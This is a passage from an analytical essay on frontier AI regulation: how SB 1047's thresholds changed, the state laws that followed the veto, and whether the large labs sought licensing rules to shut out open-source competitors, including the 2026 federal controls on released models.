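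Later amendments replaced the percentage with a fixed amount, first 3 × 10^25 operations and then, in August, that amount plus a cost of more than $10 million. For a model exactly at the 10^26 threshold, 25% would have been 2.5 × 10^25, so the new line was slightly higher. Dolphin's 0.03% would come to only 3 × 10^22. Cheap fine-tuning therefore remained the original developer's problem until the end, although the August text narrowed the circumstances in which it would be liable. These were the main changes after Jeffries's post:

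| Provision | Text of 16 May | June amendments | August amendments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covered models | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | No change |
| Shutdown | Copies held by "a person" | Copies the developer controls | No change |
| Fine-tuned copies | Original developer responsible, with no upper limit | Fine-tuner responsible above 25%, later from 3 × 10^25 operations | Fine-tuning must also cost over $10 million |
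| Standard of safety | "Reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities to get the exemption | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| State oversight | Frontier Model Division | Division under a five-member board | Nine-member board, no division |
| Perjury | Yes | Yes | No |

According to Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, the August text also required that the developer's failure to take reasonable care had caused or materially enabled the harm. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

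Jeffries told Goldman in July that he had read every version and that "the essence of the bill remains the same". His description was fair for the perjury clause and the idea of regulating models instead of uses. But the June changes had already dealt with his shutdown objection. In August the legislature also removed the perjury clause.

### What the threshold would have caught

The largest open-weight model of mid-2024 was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable values in a model). Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or word fragments. The usual rule of thumb gives:

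6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Llama's training run used 38% of the compute threshold. Mowshowitz cites a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, or $110 million on older chips. At those prices the run would have cost between $27 million and $42 million, so the model was well below both limits in the June text. The performance test in the May text was harder to apply because it didn't specify which benchmarks counted.

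Later open models used much less compute. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and only those count in the formula. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, it comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, comes to about 3.0 × 10^24, from 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens. Both are at roughly 3% of the threshold. Moonshot could have used five times as many active parameters and five times as many tokens and stayed under it.

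These numbers are evidence against Jeffries's claim that the bill would destroy open-source AI, at least in the near term. They also show why people worried about safety might find the threshold too weak. Newsom similarly complained in his veto message that the bill focused only on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

Jeffries also objected that "they could move the threshold up or down," as he told Goldman. The June amendments let the Frontier Model Division change the number of operations starting in 2027, but only the legislature could change the $100 million minimum, so the division couldn't have extended the bill to models that cost less than that to train. The minimum would have mattered more each year as computing got cheaper. At Clark's lower price, $100 million buys 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and if the price halves, it buys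 2.9 × 10^26.

### The laws that came after the veto

In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, though it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, use these models to argue that training compute is becoming a poor guide to danger. Such models perform better when they have more computing power to reason with after training, which a training threshold doesn't count.

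Even the total is hard to define. Ball, who had attacked SB 1047 when it was introduced, and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include failed training runs or the computing used to generate artificial training data. States could answer differently, and companies could arrange their work to stay just under the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models. A law would apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount a year on AI research or computing, which in the United States would mean perhaps five to ten firms. The rules could then cover a company's overall conduct, including how it guards against sabotage by its own staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt Jeffries's preference for regulating uses, which they say can be just as burdensome because compliance costs discourage people from adopting AI.

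Three states have since passed laws that combine the two approaches. California's SB 53, another Wiener bill, took effect in January 2026. It keeps 10^26 operations as the definition of a frontier model but applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish and follow a safety framework. Developers must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers.

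New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

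SB 53 meets several of Jeffries's objections to SB 1047. It requires no shutdown capability and doesn't make a developer liable for what strangers do with a fine-tuned copy. A state agency can recommend that the legislature change the threshold but can't change it alone. Meta and other large companies can publish their weights as long as they make the required disclosures, so start-ups can keep building on open models.

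The revenue threshold also reduces much of the fixed-cost problem, since $2 million a year is only 0.4% of $500 million. Audits will raise costs in Illinois, but only for large developers.

These laws still regulate the people who build models, which Jeffries opposes on principle. They also spare a lab with no revenue from the heaviest duties, even if it has raised billions of dollars and trains one of the most capable models in the world. Ball and Ramakrishnan's version would close that gap.

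## Whether the large labs have sought rules that shut out competitors

Jeffries's charge of regulatory capture combines three claims: the largest labs would gain from licensing, they ask for it for that reason, and it would destroy their open-source competitors. Each could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

### Gain, motive and effect

Jeffries needs only facts about costs and prices to show that the large labs would gain from licensing, and those facts mostly support him. A fixed compliance cost is a smaller burden for a big company than for a small one. A good open model also limits what a closed lab can charge. *The Structural Case for Open-Source AI* (2026), from the investment newsletter A Letter a Day, listed open source as a risk to the premium prices of closed labs that were preparing to go public. But a licence can also delay a lab's own models, so how much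 the lab gains depends on how the regulator behaves.

The labs' motives are harder to establish. An internal memo describing licensing as a way to stop competitors would nearly settle the question, but Jeffries offers nothing like that, so the remaining evidence is the labs' public record. A company that wanted to shut out competitors would back rules that hurt them more than itself, even if the rules did little for safety, and would fight safety rules that mainly cost it money.

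The claim about open source is a prediction. Testing it properly would require comparing what open-source developers released before and after a licensing law took effect.

Proof that the labs had a selfish motive wouldn't make licensing a bad policy. A company that makes smoke alarms would profit from a law requiring one in every bedroom, but the law might still save lives. The company's motive is a good reason to check its figures on fires and whether the drafters wrote the law around its product. A lab's motive is likewise a reason to ask whether an AI rule tests for dangerous abilities or mostly creates paperwork that only a rich company can complete.

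Defenders of open models also have financial interests. Nvidia, which campaigns for open weights, sells chips to the companies that run them. Investors in start-ups that build on other companies' models want those models to be cheap. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley told Newcomer that nobody wants to depend on a single supplier, and added, "Anyone not at the model layer wants this to happen." Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complained that self-interest on all sides had largely taken over the debate. Neither Nvidia's profits nor OpenAI's are evidence of whether open models are safe.

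### SB 1047 and Altman's reversal

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a bill they could have supported if they had wanted regulation to keep others out. In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI.

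Anthropic withheld its support in July 2024 and asked the legislature to drop the proposed state agency and to rely on penalties after harm instead of enforcement beforehand. After the August amendments met some of these requests, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not fully endorse it.

This record weakens Jeffries's account of the bill as a plan to give a small group of companies control of advanced AI. Two of the companies most likely to belong to that group tried to stop the bill. Their opposition may have been as self-interested as he thinks their support for licensing was, since the bill exposed them to large penalties. OpenAI preferred federal rules and may still have wanted a federal licence. The changes Anthropic requested reduced the burden on every covered developer, including Anthropic, which would be an odd request from a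 company trying to shut out competitors.

Altman's Senate testimony in May 2025 makes it hard to argue that OpenAI still wanted a federal licence. According to Lima-Strong's (2025) summary in *Transcript*, he said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous". The licence he had proposed two years earlier depended on such vetting. Asked about a much weaker idea, having the National Institute of Standards and Technology set standards for AI, he answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

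Altman argued against requiring approval at the 2025 hearing, which weakens the claim that he had asked for licences in 2023 to block competitors. If that had been OpenAI's main motive, it would have had more reason to want licensing in 2025, when cheap competitors were arriving. DeepSeek had released R1, a strong open-weight model, less than four months before the hearing, and Altman told the senators that America's lead over China was "not a huge amount of time".

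The reversal supports a broader suspicion that OpenAI's views on regulation follow its business needs. In 2023 it had a large lead, and Congress was worried about safety. By 2025 it needed data centres and electricity, and President Trump had made removing obstacles to AI a priority. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S*, noted that Altman said almost nothing in his testimony about AI safety, which he had brought up constantly in 2023. The models had become more capable since then, so the danger he had described hadn't gone away. He may also have sincerely changed his mind because he feared losing to China. Neither explanation requires a plan to shut out start-ups.

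### The federal controls of 2026

A year later the federal government began holding back models anyway. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.

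This is close to the capability threshold that Altman had said he preferred to a compute threshold, except that outsiders can't see the tests. The order also rules out using this section to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Ten days later, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a secret letter directing it to deny foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (a version of Mythos with more safeguards). The legal basis was export control, and lawyers disagree about whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's question.

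According to The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI*, Anthropic cut off all its users, including Americans, because it saw no other way to comply. The Commerce Department lifted the ban on Fable on 30 June, after Anthropic adjusted the safeguards, and access returned the next day.

On 26 June, OpenAI also limited a release at the government's request. It had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone but gave access only to a small group of partners, which Altman announced as "Bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

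Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, called the result a licensing regime in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step creates such a regime but thinks the steps together do, because what happened to Anthropic serves as a threat to everyone else. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and refused to publish it. When Conner (2026) returned to the subject that October in *The Many Open Questions*, written for Lawfare, the framework was still secret, and outsiders didn't know which models it covered or who had access to it.

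"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to Fable, since the government withdrew permission to offer a product and later restored it. The term fits GPT-5.6 less well because no order compelled OpenAI to wait, although a company that had just seen a competitor lose its best models would have thought hard before refusing. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the system the worst version of a licensing regime. The Fable decision apparently followed a report from Amazon that somebody could get around the model's safeguards, and the government had no agreed threshold for what was too dangerous to release.

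These events don't fit Jeffries's account of capture. The controls first applied to two closed labs, and neither seems to have wanted them. For 19 days Anthropic couldn't sell its best models, while anyone could still download GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that The Economist rated as good as the best American models of the previous generation. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework left out open models. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said of two Chinese model families. The framework excludes open models partly because officials can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

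The same events give more support to Jeffries's distrust of gatekeepers. A few officials made decisions worth a great deal of money, in secret and under a law meant for something else. Conner worries that a president could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. Such political favouritism can happen without industry lobbying, but it could distort competition at least as badly. A week after the Commerce letter, Lambert and Xu (2026) feared in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that open models might be next.

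### The dispute over open weights

Jeffries had given a similar warning a month earlier, when he posted on X on 17 May 2026 that the big labs might get open models banned on national-security grounds. Only the opening sentence of the post is his. The rest, including the detailed reasoning, is quoted from someone else. No comment by him on the events of June and July has turned up.

By July, Moonshot had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, and some US officials were reportedly considering barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and pointed out that closed labs stood to benefit from greater scrutiny of such models. This is the best evidence for Jeffries's suspicion, but it doesn't show that either company asked for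 a ban. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness". The company wanted open models to fit within a national framework but hadn't explained how that would work.

Supporters of open models answered on 24 July with a letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its 25 original signatories included Meta, Microsoft, IBM and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Much of the letter resembles Jeffries's 2023 essay. The signatories say that open-source software now supports most of the internet, and argue that transparency can be safer than obscurity and that protections should respond to demonstrated harms. They are franker than Jeffries about the drawbacks, admitting that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace.

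They also ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, which would be good business for Nvidia. They defend distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs, but accept that the law should deal with unlawful forms of it. Distillation can help companies that build open models catch up more cheaply, and the closed labs whose models they copy from would like to limit it.

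OpenAI and Google added their names over the following weekend, which left Anthropic as the only frontier lab to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August. OpenAI's signature is awkward for anyone who thinks it was working for a ban, though signing a letter is cheap. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* observed that almost everything OpenAI had done since it stopped being open pointed in the opposite direction. (It had released open-weight models in August 2025, its first since GPT-2.)

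Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He rejected banning American companies from using Chinese models, arguing that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He added that such a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition", but that this had never been his goal.

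He asked for three other measures:

1. Stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
2. Act against industrial-scale distillation.
3. Require safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Limits on chips and distillation would make it harder for Chinese developers to compete with Anthropic. Amodei says his concern is military, and that whether the Chinese models are open is irrelevant to it. He could sincerely believe this and still profit from the limits.

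The testing requirement matters most for Jeffries's argument. Amodei would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, and would apply the same tests to his own company. But he doesn't say what should happen when a model fails. If a developer may not release a model that fails, the requirement works like a licence. A closed lab could add safeguards and try again, whereas Howard had argued in 2023 that an open frontier model could never meet such a condition. Amodei answers that research may yet make open weights safer, and that testing should determine whether they pose a greater risk.

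Foundation Capital, a venture firm with an interest in cheap models, said Anthropic's requests amounted to close to a ban. That is an exaggeration for models that would pass the tests, but it may be accurate for an open model with serious bioweapons abilities. Amodei would presumably defend that outcome. He argues that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years. The letter's signatories reply that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Their argument is more convincing for software, which a defender can patch in days, than for vaccines.

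A dispute in Massachusetts is more useful for judging motive, because the labs disagreed. Anthropic endorsed a bill that would have required independent testing every six months, with public reports, and let the state attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI later endorsed a version without those provisions, Axios reported. The bill Anthropic endorsed would have imposed costs and legal risks on Anthropic itself. Large companies can bear such costs more easily than small ones, so the endorsement doesn't rule out a wish to shut out competitors, but OpenAI could have borne them too and preferred the weaker bill.

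Google DeepMind's proposal carries a more familiar risk of capture. On 14 July its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, suggested a standards body that would test models before release. The industry would pay for it and the federal government would oversee it. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, the body's voluntary reviews could eventually become binding rules on access to the most powerful systems. The labs have expertise that the government lacks, and The Economist favours a similar arrangement. But a body that depends on the largest labs for money could easily adopt their view of safety. A start-up would want to know who appoints the board and whether companies could appeal against its decisions.

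David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had raised the charge of capture in July, continued his attack in August. According to Fortune (2026), he said a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and would leave models waiting for approval while China went ahead. His warning about queues is reasonable, but it carries less weight because the administration he advises had just made OpenAI wait 12 days.

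### How far open models trail

Open-weight models have done well during this debate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September the four highest-scoring models on a broad index of benchmarks were closed and the next four were open. The best open model was three points behind the leader and cost 60% as much. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, campaigns for open source, but the scores come from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap between open and closed models at about four months, while Suleyman had expected two to three years.

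Mozilla reached a similar figure, 4.4 months, from data on how long a task a model can handle, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The length of task that the best closed models can manage doubles about every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months gives them this advantage:

2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

Closed models can do tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. But the length of tasks open models can do has been doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That is very uncertain, because some open developers learn from the outputs of closed models and would have less to learn from them as the gap narrowed.

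A gap this small makes Jeffries's worry about licensing more serious. If a government required a licence for any model as capable as today's best closed one, open developers could reach that threshold in about four months, so an exemption for less capable models would cover them only briefly.

The best open models are Chinese, partly because of American policy. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* links China's focus on cheap open-weight models to the limits that US export controls put on its computing power. A developer short of chips can publish its weights and let foreign cloud companies run the model for customers. Fortune (2026) described this strategy and added that publishing weights brings Chinese firms worldwide attention and help from outside researchers. Distillation has also helped them catch up, although Amodei and the letter's signatories disagree about how much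 of it is legitimate. The leading American labs have plenty of chips and earn their money by selling access, so they have less reason to give their best models away.

An American licence would therefore do little to protect American labs from the competitors that worry them most. It would bind an open-source start-up in California but not Moonshot, which could keep publishing weights from Beijing. To keep Moonshot's Kimi out of the American market, the government would also have to ban its use. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

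No US law has yet required a licence to build or release an AI model, so Jeffries's prediction that licensing would destroy open source remains untested. The success of open models since 2023 can't refute it, because no such law applied to them.
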